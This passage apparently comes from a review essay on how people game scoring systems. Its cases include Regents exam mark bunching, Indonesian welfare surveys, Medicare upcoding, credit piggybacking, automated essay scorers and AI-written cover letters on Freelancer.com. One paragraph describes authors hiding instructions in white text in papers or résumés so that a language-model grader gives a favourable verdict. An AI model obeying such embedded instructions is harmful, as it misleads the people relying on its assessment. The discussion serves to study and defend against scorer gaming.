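Suppose the curve predicts 1,000 exams at each mark from 60 to 65, but the records contain 600 at each mark from 60 to 64 and 3,000 at 65. The 2,000 exams missing below the threshold match the 2,000 extra ones at 65, so teachers apparently raised 40 percent of the exams that would have fallen just short.

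The real figure was about 44 percent of exams near the thresholds, or 6 percent of all exams. According to Andrews (2016), students were five times as likely to score 65 as 64 in English, and 14 times as likely in history.

A spike in the distribution can also have a harmless cause. Markers use a chart to convert the points on each exam into a final mark, and sometimes two totals become the same mark. In a biology exam from June 2004, 1,820 students received 77, about twice as many as received 76 or 78, because two totals converted to 77. Dee and colleagues corrected for this. Students who retake an exam until they pass can also cause a spike, so the researchers counted only first attempts.

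Another complication was that the state required schools to re-mark mathematics and science exams that scored between 60 and 64. Honest re-marking would correct some errors, but it would move marks in both directions and take some well past 65. Nearly all of the extra mathematics and science exams were at exactly 55 or 65. As another check, Dee and colleagues looked at tests for younger pupils, which also had important thresholds but which the state marked centrally, and found no bunching.

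Real improvement can also produce bunching if people know exactly how much improvement they need. A borrower who pays down a card until utilisation is just under 50 percent has really reduced the debt, but will still land right beside the threshold. Regents students could hardly aim so precisely, because only the markers had the conversion charts.

A smooth distribution of scores does not prove that nobody gamed them. If teachers had added three points to every exam, the whole distribution would have moved up without any bunching. Dee and colleagues therefore measure only the extra manipulation around the thresholds. Checking for bunching also misses gaming with uncertain results, such as coaching, which does not make scores bunch.

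### Why teachers raised the marks

Dee and colleagues found little sign that teachers raised marks for their own benefit. Teachers raised the marks on 60 percent of exams near the thresholds in 2001 and 2002, before federal and city programmes began to judge schools by their results, and on 42 percent from 2008 to 2010, when both programmes were in force. In an experiment that offered schools bonuses of up to $3,000 per staff member, teachers raised the marks on 41 percent of such exams in schools that could earn bonuses and 44 percent in the others. The researchers suggest that teachers mainly wanted to spare students the consequences of narrowly failing.

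The marks also give some idea of what was easy to change. A teacher can award another point for an essay more easily than alter a multiple-choice answer. A June 2001 chemistry exam with only multiple-choice questions showed bunching too, but much less than similar exams from that time. In English, one extra essay point typically raised the final mark by four, so a student with 61 needed one extra essay point to pass and a student with 60 needed two. Teachers seem to have been less willing to add two.

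These patterns show which changes were harder, but they don't measure the difficulty in money, as the payments in Nairobi did. Teachers raised the scores on 24 percent of exams near the thresholds at the 10th-percentile school and 56 percent at the 90th-percentile school. Teachers at the second school may have had less supervision or more sympathy for their students, but the marks don't show which. The practice seemed to depend on the particular group of teachers. Where the same teachers stayed in a subject, its rate tended to persist from one period to the next, but where all of them left, the earlier rate predicted almost nothing about the later one.

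### What happened when the rules changed

In February 2011 the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* reported the suspicious pattern of marks. In May the state told schools to stop re-marking exams on the basis of their final scores. In 2012 New York City began a pilot in which some schools sent some of their exams to central sites, where teachers from other schools marked them. The remaining schools joined by June 2013.

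| June exams | Rule | Marks raised near 65, pilot schools | Marks raised near 65, other schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Own school marks and may re-mark | 73% | 62% |
| 2011 | Own school marks once | 17% | 13% |
| 2012 | Central marking in pilot schools only | 0.4% | 12% |
| 2013 | Central marking everywhere | None detected | None detected |

The 2010 rates are higher than the average for earlier years because they cover only the 65 threshold, which by then mattered much more than 55. The ban on second marking removed most of the gaming without any new penalty, although the newspaper reports may also have made teachers more cautious. The pilot is good evidence that central marking stopped the rest, since schools outside the pilot hardly changed between 2011 and 2012.

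The reforms also help to show what users would have done if they couldn't game the score, which is usually hard to learn from records. Dee and colleagues compared students with marks around 65 before and after the reforms, using students with higher marks to allow for other changes over time. The share of students near the threshold who passed at the first attempt fell by 27 percentage points. Many then retook the exam, and within two years the drop had shrunk to 11 points. The share who reached at least 70 within two years rose by about 10 points, and the share who reached 75 by about 4.

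For some students, then, the raised mark had replaced further study. Part of their later gain may have come from practice or from better luck when they sat the exam again. But Dee and colleagues also found that a raised mark made students about 10 percentage points less likely to meet the requirements for a more advanced diploma, which suggests that some had missed material they needed for later courses.

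Other students gave up when nobody raised their marks. Having a mark raised increased a student's chance of graduating from high school by about 17 percentage points. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh's model allows for both responses.

### Televisions in Indonesia

Every few years, the Indonesian government sends interviewers to millions of homes to find out who qualifies for welfare. They record assets and living conditions, and a secret formula predicts how poor each household is. A household could game the formula by misreporting, for instance by not mentioning a television it owns. Deciding not to buy a television would also be gaming, even though the answer would be true, because a household is no poorer for keeping the money. To change the underlying quality, it would have to become poorer, for instance by working less. *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests* (Banerjee, Hanna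 and colleagues, 2020) cites research suggesting that targeted benefits don't greatly reduce work in developing countries.

The researchers arranged for the government to vary its 2015 census questionnaire at random, to see whether households lied about their assets or bought fewer of them. The census covered 25 million households in 34 provinces. Interviewers asked about flat-screen televisions in some provinces and the number of rooms in the others. They also asked about either mobile phone SIM cards or modern toilets, again assigned at random. The final formula used none of the four answers, but households couldn't know that.

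About six months later, a separate national survey asked nearly 300,000 households about the same assets. Where the census had asked about televisions, reported ownership of flat-screen televisions was 1.7 percentage points lower. This was a fall of roughly 15 percent, since about 11 percent of households reported owning one.

Shop sales showed no such fall. Households already owned most of their televisions before the census, so a 15 percent drop in ownership within six months would have required sales to fall by 61 percent. Sales in the provinces with the television question were about 5 percent higher than expected, and the data rule out a decline of more than about 4 percent. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that at least 96 percent of the fall in reported ownership came from people underreporting what they owned.

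Shop sales provide a second measure that is not tied to any reward, which most records lack. The figures came from a market research firm whose network covers 85 to 90 percent of sales of large flat-screen televisions. They leave out second-hand sales, but those would have to be very large to change the conclusion.

The questions about rooms, toilets and SIM cards had no detectable effect on people's answers. Interviewers usually walk through the house, so a household can't easily hide a room, but it can cover a television with a cloth. SIM cards are easy to hide, but nearly everyone has one, so people may not have seen them as a sign of wealth. Banerjee and colleagues also calculate that hiding a television would have helped more than hiding the other assets. If the formula had included all four, hiding a television would have raised many owners' chance of qualifying by 12 percentage points,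 compared with 3.5 to 7 points for the others.

The evidence that people misreported what they owned is weaker than the evidence that sales did not fall. The difference in reported ownership had disappeared by March 2017. Without the statistical controls added for precision, the earlier difference is not significant after correcting for the testing of four assets. The survey also had no influence on who received benefits, so people gained nothing by hiding a television from it. They may have confused the survey with the census, but the study doesn't measure how many people lied in the census.

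People do sometimes change what they buy or build to suit a rule, and this result does not show otherwise. When England and Scotland taxed houses by their windows in the 18th and 19th centuries, owners boarded windows up. That rule was public and depended on one feature, whereas Indonesia's census recorded 34 assets and housing characteristics, and few people would give up a television for an unknown effect on a secret score. Officials in Colombia knew the formula, so they could aim for a score of exactly 47.

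### Diagnosis codes and hospital care

Medicare, the American health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, pays hospitals a fixed price for each patient, set by the patient's diagnosis group. Many groups came in pairs, with a higher price for patients who had complications. At first, hospitals also received the higher price for older patients without complications. In 1988 Medicare dropped the age rule and recalculated the prices. The average price rose by 11 percent for the higher-priced groups and fell by 6 percent for the lower-priced ones.

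For example, if the payments for the two groups had been $6,000 and $4,000, they would now be $6,660 and $3,760. Recording a complication would bring the hospital an extra $2,900 instead of $2,000 for the same patient and treatment.

Dafny (2005), in *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?*, used this reform to separate changes in coding from changes in care. Hospitals responded mainly by "upcoding", or assigning patients to codes that pay more, and for-profit hospitals did so most. Dafny found little evidence that hospitals admitted more patients with the diagnoses whose prices had risen or treated those patients more intensively.

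NBER's *How Hospitals Respond to Changes in Medicare Reimbursements*, which summarises an earlier version of the study, reports that Dafny used a 20 percent sample of Medicare hospital stays from 1985 to 1991. It puts the gain to hospitals at $330 million to $425 million a year. Hospitals upcoded more where the price difference between the two groups was larger, as the models would predict. Dafny concludes that hospitals use sophisticated coding strategies to increase their total payment, and mostly don't change treatment or admissions in response to the price of a particular diagnosis.

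The result fits the argument that gaming is usually cheaper. A hospital needs staff and equipment to treat patients more intensively, while entering a new code takes a few minutes. But upcoding isn't always misreporting. A coder may invent a complication, or may read the notes more carefully and find a real one that the hospital would once have left out because it made little difference to the payment. Adding a real complication makes the record more accurate. Payment records show which code the hospital submitted, but only an independent review of the patients' notes would show how many of the new complications were real.

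### Renting a place on a stranger's credit record

American cardholders can name another person as an *authorised user*, who may use the card but isn't liable for the debt. The account's whole history, including the years before that person was added, then usually appears on their credit record. Parents do this to help their children build a record. In 2007, companies began selling the same arrangement between strangers, which is called renting a tradeline or *piggybacking*. The buyer pays a fee, part of which goes to the cardholder, but doesn't receive a card or the account number.

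A rule against discrimination made the practice possible. Since 1975, the Federal Reserve's Regulation B has required lenders to report and consider accounts on which an applicant is a spouse's authorised user, because many married women had no credit record of their own. Lenders generally reported all authorised users without identifying which were spouses, so scoring models could not distinguish spouses from strangers who had paid to be added.

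Avery, Brevoort and Canner (2010), in *Credit Where None is Due?*, estimated how much a rented account could raise a person's credit score. They added a simulated card to each of 232,467 credit records from 2003. The card had 16 years of perfect payments, a $15,000 limit and a $1 balance. They recalculated the scores with a model that Federal Reserve staff had built to resemble commercial ones. The model gives scores as percentiles, so a person with a score of 45 ranks above about 45 percent of people.

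| Accounts already on the record | Average score before | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or fewer | 44.6 | 19.4 |
| 3 to 5 | 42.8 | 9.6 |
| 6 to 10 | 48.1 | 6.0 |
| More than 10 | 53.7 | 3.5 |

Piggybacking raised scores by an average of 6.9 points across all borrowers. People with short records gained most because the new account made up a large part of the data used to score them. More than a quarter of borrowers in the lowest tier, subprime, moved up to near-prime, and over a third of near-prime borrowers moved up to prime. Piggybacking does much less to help people with bad records. Only 8 percent of subprime borrowers with at least two late payments in the past two years moved up a tier.

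These gains are close to the maximum, since the simulated card was older and had a higher credit limit than most real ones. They measure how well gaming works, but not how many people would pay for it.

VantageScore, a competitor of FICO, ignored authorised-user accounts altogether. Fair Isaac kept them in the FICO score but gave them less weight. When Avery and colleagues rebuilt their own model without these accounts, its overall result on a common measure of how well a score separates good borrowers from bad ones fell only from 57.1 to 57.0. The loss of accuracy was generally greater for people with few accounts or short credit histories, who can also gain the most by gaming this feature. For them, a relative's account can be a useful sign of financial support.

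The outcomes in this test run only to the end of 2004, before companies began selling places on strangers' accounts. If many people have bought them since, authorised-user accounts may now predict repayment less well than they did in the study.

The practice was still possible in July 2026, when the consumer website CardRates listed American Express, Bank of America, Chase and Citi among the issuers that report accounts to authorised users' credit records. Two smaller issuers, Credit One and Merrick Bank, report an authorised user only if that person is the main cardholder's spouse, according to the online loan marketplace LendingTree.

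Microblink's *Credit Piggybacking*, a glossary entry from a technology vendor, describes renting an account as a legal grey area. Renting may be bank fraud when someone uses it to get credit that a lender would otherwise refuse. Microblink says many scoring models now discount authorised-user accounts, particularly when the two people share neither an address nor a surname. This check could make renting a stranger's account less useful without penalising most families, though it might also discount the account of a grandmother who has a different surname and lives in another town. Microblink also says fraudsters rent accounts to give invented identities a credit history without waiting years to build one. These commercial pages are weak evidence about how scoring models work, and they contain no estimate of how common the practice is.

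Avery and colleagues didn't try to count the people who piggyback, because a credit record looks much the same whether the cardholder is a parent or a stranger. They mention a 2007 Fitch Ratings study that found authorised-user accounts on the records of mortgage borrowers who defaulted despite high scores. Those borrowers may not have rented the accounts, since more than a third of people with a credit score have at least one authorised-user account. Even if researchers could identify the renters, the records wouldn't show what they had paid, or whether they would otherwise have built their own credit record or gone without the loan.

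## Essays and job applications in the age of AI writing tools

Anyone can now get a polished essay or cover letter almost for free, whereas renting a place on a stranger's credit record costs a fee. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce fluent text on any subject in seconds. Before them, people who wanted a good essay or letter had to write it or find someone who could, and the effort this took gave employers and examiners some information about the writer. Even then, writers who knew what scoring software counted could easily fool it.

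### Nonsense essays with top marks

Ellis Page developed automated essay scoring in the 1960s. A computer could count uncommon words, which good writers tend to use more often, even though it couldn't judge whether a student had chosen the right words. E-rater, the essay scorer of the American testing organisation ETS, still worked in much the same way in the 2010s. It measured about a dozen features, such as grammar errors, word length and the rarity of the vocabulary, and weighted them to match human graders' marks as closely as possible.

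*The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) describes a test that showed how little these features had to do with meaning. In 2014, Perelman and three students built a program that turned one to three keywords into grammatical nonsense full of long, rare words. A typical sentence reads "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration."

Perelman submitted 38 of these essays to ETS's practice site for the GRE, an admission test for American graduate schools. None scored below 4 on the 1-to-6 scale, and 16 got a 6. Length seems to have helped, since 14 of those 16 had between 950 and 999 words. Perelman made the longer ones by shuffling together the paragraphs of two essays on the same keywords.

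ETS confirmed the problem on a larger scale. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor generated 106,239 nonsense essays for *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (2018), and the 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5. A 2016 version with three new features was only somewhat stricter.

They then trained a detector on the features e-rater already used. E-rater had added up these features without checking whether their values were plausible for a real essay. The nonsense essays used such rare words that their vocabulary scores didn't overlap with those of real essays, so the detector correctly sorted all 41,260 essays in a test set. Among 434,656 real exam essays, it flagged 90 by the paper's detailed count (the summary gives 76). Human graders had already given 89 of the 90 the lowest mark or judged them unscorable.

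Perelman replied that the detector solved a nonexistent problem, because no student can run the generator in an exam room. But students can memorise long words and pad their paragraphs, and the detector wasn't built to catch that. ETS researchers had tested a mild version of this by replacing up to 5 percent of an essay's words with longer, rarer synonyms. Cahill and colleagues report that between 80 and 90 percent of the marks stayed the same. But Perelman points out that 5 percent is only ten words in a 200-word essay.

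On one GRE essay, e-rater gave test takers from mainland China over half a point more on average than human graders did. ETS researchers suggested that coaching schools might be having students memorise large chunks of text, which the software would reward but a human might recognise as irrelevant. Other explanations are possible, but students could use this method.

For important exams, ETS also compares e-rater's mark with a human grader's. If the two are far apart, ETS sends the essay to further human graders and usually discards the software's mark. This defence doesn't depend on recognising any particular trick, because a student has to fool people as well as the software. That was difficult with nonsense but is much easier with text from a modern language model.

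### Language models as graders

Repeating an answer used to be an effective way to raise its score. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, cite a study in which duplicating the text added an average of 0.93 points on a 1-to-6 scale, even though the scorer was a fairly modern neural network. They tried this and other tricks on a scorer that uses language models.

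Their company, Acuity Insights, built the scorer for a test of personal and professional skills. Students read or watch a scenario, such as two friends arguing over how to run a group project, and write what they would do. The language model looks for relevant behaviour in the answer, such as a suggestion for resolving the conflict, and a simple statistical formula turns the results into a score from 1 to 5. Walsh and Ivan altered 545 real answers and scored them again.

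| Change to the answer | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 3.11 |
| Second copy of the whole answer | 2.82 |
| Sentence naming the skill the question tests | 3.09 |
| Summary of the scenario | 3.12 |
| Stock sentence about being respectful and non-judgmental | 3.28 |
| Random errors in 30% of characters | 2.98 |
| Random errors in 40% of characters | 2.24 |

Padding no longer helps, and repetition lowers the score. Answers that the researchers paired with the wrong question also got very low scores. Spelling errors had little effect until the text became almost unreadable, as the company intended, since the test doesn't measure spelling.

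The stock sentence added 0.17 points. Scores also became less spread out, so weak answers probably gained more than strong ones. The effect is small, but a student can memorise the sentence in a minute, and Walsh and Ivan didn't test the effect of combining several such sentences.

These results come from a company testing its own product, mostly against tricks that worked on older software. A student with a chatbot would more likely ask for an answer that shows good collaboration than submit the same paragraph twice. The scorer would presumably reward that answer, because it would contain exactly the behaviour the scorer is designed to detect. The scorer can assess whether a text describes good teamwork, but not whether the student works well in a team.

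A scorer can also be nearly perfect on ordinary answers and still be easy to game. *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* (2025) describes tests of ACTA, a system that marks short exam answers as right or wrong. On real answers, it scored 0.98 out of 1 on a common measure of accuracy. But when the researchers simulated three ways of gaming it, ACTA wrongly accepted 6, 19 and 44 percent of the gamed answers. The most successful method was to list as many plausible answers as possible, which suits a student who has narrowed the answer down but doesn't know which one is right. The researchers' defence was to add gamed answers to the training data to teach the system to reject them. Like the nonsense detector, this defence requires the system's designers to anticipate the trick.

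Language models also make a new kind of trick possible, because they can respond to instructions in the text they are grading. The author of a paper or a résumé can hide a request for a favourable verdict, for example in white letters on a white page. A human reader sees no change in the document, so this is a very pure form of gaming. Scorers can remove invisible text before grading, but authors can also word an instruction to look like part of the document.

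These tests don't show how many people would make such changes, or whether those people would be better or worse candidates than the rest.

### Guessing what an AI assessor wants

People change how they describe themselves when they think an AI is scoring them, even if they know nothing about how it scores. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants. In most of them, participants made an application, or imagined making one, and learned that either an AI or a person would assess it. Those who expected an AI described themselves as more analytical and less intuitive.

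In one study, participants rated how analytical their approach was on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.42 among those who were not being assessed, 5.60 among those who expected a human assessor, and 5.85 among those who expected an AI. People therefore adjusted their answers for both kinds of assessor, but more than twice as much for the AI.

People can change a self-rating without effort, but they don't become more analytical in the few minutes between reading the instructions and answering. The shift is therefore gaming, although it doesn't have to be a conscious lie, because someone who is analytical at work and intuitive at home can honestly emphasise either. The baseline is also a self-description, so it may not be accurate.

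Most of the studies had low stakes, but the effect also appeared when the answers had consequences. In one study, 1,789 people ranked eight of their own attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, to gain entry to a pool of research participants. Those assessed by an algorithm ranked the analytical ones higher. In a small field trial on the freelance website Upwork, applicants for an event planner job averaged 4.41 out of 7 when rating how analytical they were if the advertisement mentioned an AI assessor, and 4.02 if it mentioned a human. The researchers couldn't fully randomise who saw which advertisement.

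The effects are modest, but they can matter when selection depends on a threshold. If an employer selected only people who rated themselves above 6, 27 percent of participants in one study would have qualified only when an AI assessed them. This figure depends on the threshold, which the researchers chose as an example. It also includes people whose answers would have changed from one day to another regardless of the assessor, since each participant faced the two assessors several days apart.

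Goergen and colleagues traced the effect to a belief that AI gives most weight to analytical traits. When they asked participants why their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong, the difference between the AI and human conditions disappeared. When they asked why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuition, participants described themselves as less analytical than people facing a human evaluator did. So the prompts changed what people pretended to be, but did not necessarily make them more candid.

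People tried to game a rule they could only guess at, as with the secret rules in the Nairobi phone experiment. Their guess may well be wrong for a modern language model, and an intuitive person applying for a job that calls for intuition could lower their chances by sounding analytical. Laws in the European Union and New York City require organisations to disclose that they use AI to assess people, so more applicants will make such guesses. Employers may be able to reduce the effect by leaving the final decision to a person. When participants learned that an AI would do the first assessment but a human would decide, the shift was smaller, though it didn't disappear.

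### Cover letters at the click of a button

On Freelancer.com, employers post short jobs, such as fixing a web page, and workers around the world bid for them with a price and a brief cover letter. On April 19, 2023, the site launched a tool that wrote the letter from the job post and the worker's profile. Workers needed a membership costing at least $8.95 a month to use it. Employers couldn't see who had access or which letters came from the tool.

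Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, used the launch to measure what happens when good letters become easy to write. They studied eight months of data on about 5.8 million bids for jobs in web programming and internet marketing. To estimate the effect of access, they compared how letters changed after the launch for workers with and without the tool. This comparison removes any change that affected both groups equally.

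OpenAI had released GPT-4, which could also write cover letters, a month before the launch. The researchers assume that its effect on the difference between the two groups had settled by then. Paying members also bid far more often than the other group, but before the launch the two groups' letters were about equally tailored.

The researchers measured tailoring by how many distinctive words a letter shared with the job post, on a scale from 0 to 1. Before the launch, a letter that was one standard deviation more tailored had about a 17 percent better chance of winning the job. The measure is crude. One letter from the tool, for a job adding a sideways-scrolling section to a website, began by repeating the request almost word for word and scored 0.54, compared with an average of around 0.11.

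Access to the tool raised tailoring by an average of 0.16 standard deviations. This average includes many letters that workers with access wrote without it. For the letters that workers wrote with the tool because they had access, the estimated increase was 1.31 standard deviations.

Workers with access to the tool also seemed to get more callbacks, meaning that an employer started a private chat with them. The estimated increase was 0.38 percentage points from a base of 7.37 percent, or about 5 percent. But the result becomes statistically insignificant if the two groups' callback rates would have diverged even slightly without the tool, so it is unclear from the study whether individual workers gained anything.

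The change in what letters told employers is much clearer:

| | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Extra chance of a callback for a letter one standard deviation more tailored | 0.49 points | 0.24 points |
| Link between tailoring and job offers | Positive | None detectable |
| Link between reputation score and callbacks | Positive | 22% stronger |

The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 52 percent, and the drop began in the first month. It was larger among employers who had hired on the site before (51 percent) than among those who hadn't (29 percent), perhaps because the experienced employers noticed how much the letters had changed. Employers rewarded tailoring less at every level, from the most generic letters to the most tailored, so the drop wasn't just a result of most letters becoming good enough to pass.

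On Freelancer.com, workers who had previously written generic cover letters gained the most from the AI writing tool. Those whose earlier letters were one standard deviation more tailored than average gained only about half as much as the average worker. Letters became less informative while the gap between writers narrowed. In Qian and Yu's model, by contrast, letters become uninformative because some applicants are much better than others at using AI.

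Workers who didn't use the tool were affected too. The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 70 percent for letters from the tool and by 36 percent for other letters. Some of those other letters may have come from ChatGPT, but the data can't show whether they did. Still, employers couldn't reliably tell which workers had written their own letters, so those who did probably benefited less from the effort.

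Employers relied more on reputation instead. The site calculates a reputation score from a worker's past jobs and reviews, which no writing tool can produce. Cui and colleagues found no change in how many jobs employers filled, how many jobs workers completed or what the work cost. The market therefore kept functioning, at least for the few months the data cover. But relying more on reputation makes it harder for newcomers to get a first job, however good they are. Other scorers may not have this option, since a university can't look up reviews of an applicant's previous degrees.

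### What a customised letter used to be worth

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs on the same site over a longer period, from January 2021 to July 2024. They had a language model grade applications on nine questions, such as whether the worker had understood the goal of the task, and combined the answers into a score from 0 to 18. A letter almost identical to another by the same worker got no points for customisation.

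They then worked out how much employers were willing to pay for a better letter. Employers choose between workers with different letters and prices, so their choices show how much less a worker with a worse letter has to charge to have the same chance of being hired. Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a letter one standard deviation better was worth the same to employers as a price $25.67 lower, on jobs with budgets between $30 and $250. In the spring and summer of 2024, it was worth $14.85.

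This comparison understates the change, because scores had become more spread out, so a standard deviation covered more points. The value per point fell from about $9 to about $3. Over the same period, the value of a reputation one standard deviation better rose from $28 to $46, which agrees with the shift that Cui and colleagues found.

Galdin and Silbert could also see why employers had valued the letters. They measured effort as the time between a worker's first click on the job post and the application. Before ChatGPT, this time averaged about a minute and a half.

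Before ChatGPT, the same worker's letter scored about 0.4 points higher when the worker spent twice as long on it. Among hired workers, each extra point was associated with a 1.7 percentage point higher chance of completing the job with a five-star rating. Accounting for time spent on the letter reduced this association by about 40 percent, so letters predicted good work partly because they reflected effort.

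Neither relation held afterwards. Letters written with the site's tool scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for letters before ChatGPT, but workers who spent longer on them got slightly lower scores. A better letter no longer predicted a five-star job. Time spent on the letter still predicted one about as strongly as before, but employers can't see that time and could no longer infer it from the letter.

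Suppose a customised letter raises a programmer's chance of getting a job by 2 percentage points, and the job is worth $100 to the programmer. The letter is then worth $2. A good programmer quickly sees what the job involves and can write the letter in $1 worth of time, while a weaker one would need $3 worth. Only the good programmer writes it, so employers are right to favour applicants who send one.

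Now a tool lets both produce the letter for 5 cents. Both send one, so employers learn almost nothing from it and stop giving it much weight. The advantage shrinks to, say, 0.1 percentage points, which makes the letter worth 10 cents. That is still more than it costs, so workers keep sending letters.

Writing the letter never made anyone a better programmer, even before people used the tool. Like the degree in Spence's model, the letter was informative because good workers could produce it more easily. The tool made the letter easier for everyone to write, but it didn't make programming easier to learn.

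### A market in which letters say nothing

The data can't show directly whether employers now hire worse workers, because ratings exist only for people who got a job and AI changed other things at the same time. Galdin and Silbert therefore modeled the pre-ChatGPT market and simulated what would happen if employers could see each worker's price, reputation, country and time of arrival but learned nothing from the letter.

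Workers in the top fifth by ability get hired 19 percent less often than before, and those in the bottom fifth 14 percent more often. The effect also depends on a worker's costs, meaning the lowest pay at which they would take the job:

| Worker | Change in hiring rate |
|---|---|
| Top fifth by ability, lowest fifth by cost | −15% |
| Top fifth by ability, highest fifth by cost | −24% |
| Bottom fifth by ability, lowest fifth by cost | +14% |
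| Bottom fifth by ability, highest fifth by cost | +39% |

Good workers with high costs lose the most, because they can't compete on price and had used the letter to show that they were worth more. Weak, high-cost workers gain the most in percentage terms, but employers still seldom hire them.

Reputation does little to make up for the loss, since the other characteristics employers can see explain only about 3 percent of the differences in ability in the model. Without letters, price matters more, and lower bids tend to come from weaker workers because better workers tend to have somewhat higher costs. Average winning bids fall by 5 percent. Workers as a group lose 4 percent of what they gain from the market, even though they no longer spend time on letters. Employers are about as well off as before because they hire weaker workers but pay less.

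These numbers depend on the strong assumption that able workers find it easier to put effort into their applications. Galdin and Silbert never observe ability, so they infer it from that effort. If letters are the main evidence of ability in the model, removing them is bound to hurt the workers classed as able. The researchers acknowledge that the direction of the result was predictable and regard its size as the finding. The link between letters and five-star jobs gives the assumption some support, but some conscientious applicants may be mediocre programmers, and some excellent programmers may not bother with letters.

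The simulation also models a more extreme change than the market had seen by 2024, when employers would still pay something for a better letter. In the real data, the average winning bid fell by about 5 percent, from $113 to $108, but the average of all bids fell almost as much. Cui and colleagues found no change in pay around the launch of the tool. Neither study covers the much more capable models that came later.

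### When using AI well is part of the job

Galdin and Silbert's simulation assumes that AI changed only the letters. But AI also helps people write code, so a programmer who was weak in 2022 may now do the work well with the right tools. An employer who wants a working web page may not care how much of it the programmer wrote unaided. In that case, skill with AI is part of the underlying quality, and an application written with AI could be a fair sample of the applicant's work. Frankel and Kartik make a similar point about scorers who want to find people with high gaming ability.

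The evidence for this on Freelancer.com is suggestive at best. Cui and colleagues measured how long workers took between opening the writing tool and sending the letter. Over three quarters of letters went out within a minute, so most workers changed little or nothing. Workers whose letters were more tailored before the tool launched spent longer editing. When the same worker spent about three minutes longer than usual on a letter, the chance of a job offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, a large difference given that only 0.44 percent of these letters led to an offer.

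This could mean that employers recognise and value good editing. But workers may also take more time over jobs that suit them, where they would have done better anyway. Galdin and Silbert also found that more time with the tool went with a slightly lower customisation score, so if editing does help, it must add something the score doesn't measure, such as a relevant detail about the worker's experience or a less mechanical tone.

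Writing tools can also remove differences that never mattered for the job. A good programmer with poor English may write a clumsy letter, and a writing tool could keep an employer from wrongly rejecting them. Cui and colleagues cite a study by Emma Wiles and colleagues in which an older kind of writing assistance helped job seekers get hired without making employers less satisfied. This benefit may have been small on Freelancer.com, though, because before ChatGPT employers there favoured customised letters but showed no detectable preference for general qualities such as clear English and a professional tone.

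The purpose of the letter matters too. Galdin and Silbert distinguish writing to inform from writing to persuade. If an applicant wants to explain that they prefer database work to web design, AI can help them say so clearly, and both sides benefit from a better match. The applicant has no reason to lie about this preference as long as there is plenty of work. But when dozens of people compete for each job, everyone wants to appear suited to it. If AI makes this easy, the employer receives dozens of equally enthusiastic letters.

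An employer who wants skill with AI needs a task on which that skill makes a visible difference. Repairing a real fault in the employer's website, with any tools allowed, might be such a task. Clicking a button that writes a letter is not, because anyone can do it. Galdin and Silbert suggest more short trial contracts, so that employers can judge people by their work. An applicant could hardly fake a repair that works, but someone has to pay for the trial and check the result. The average job in Galdin and Silbert's data attracted 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards, so an employer would still need a cheaper way to decide whom to try.
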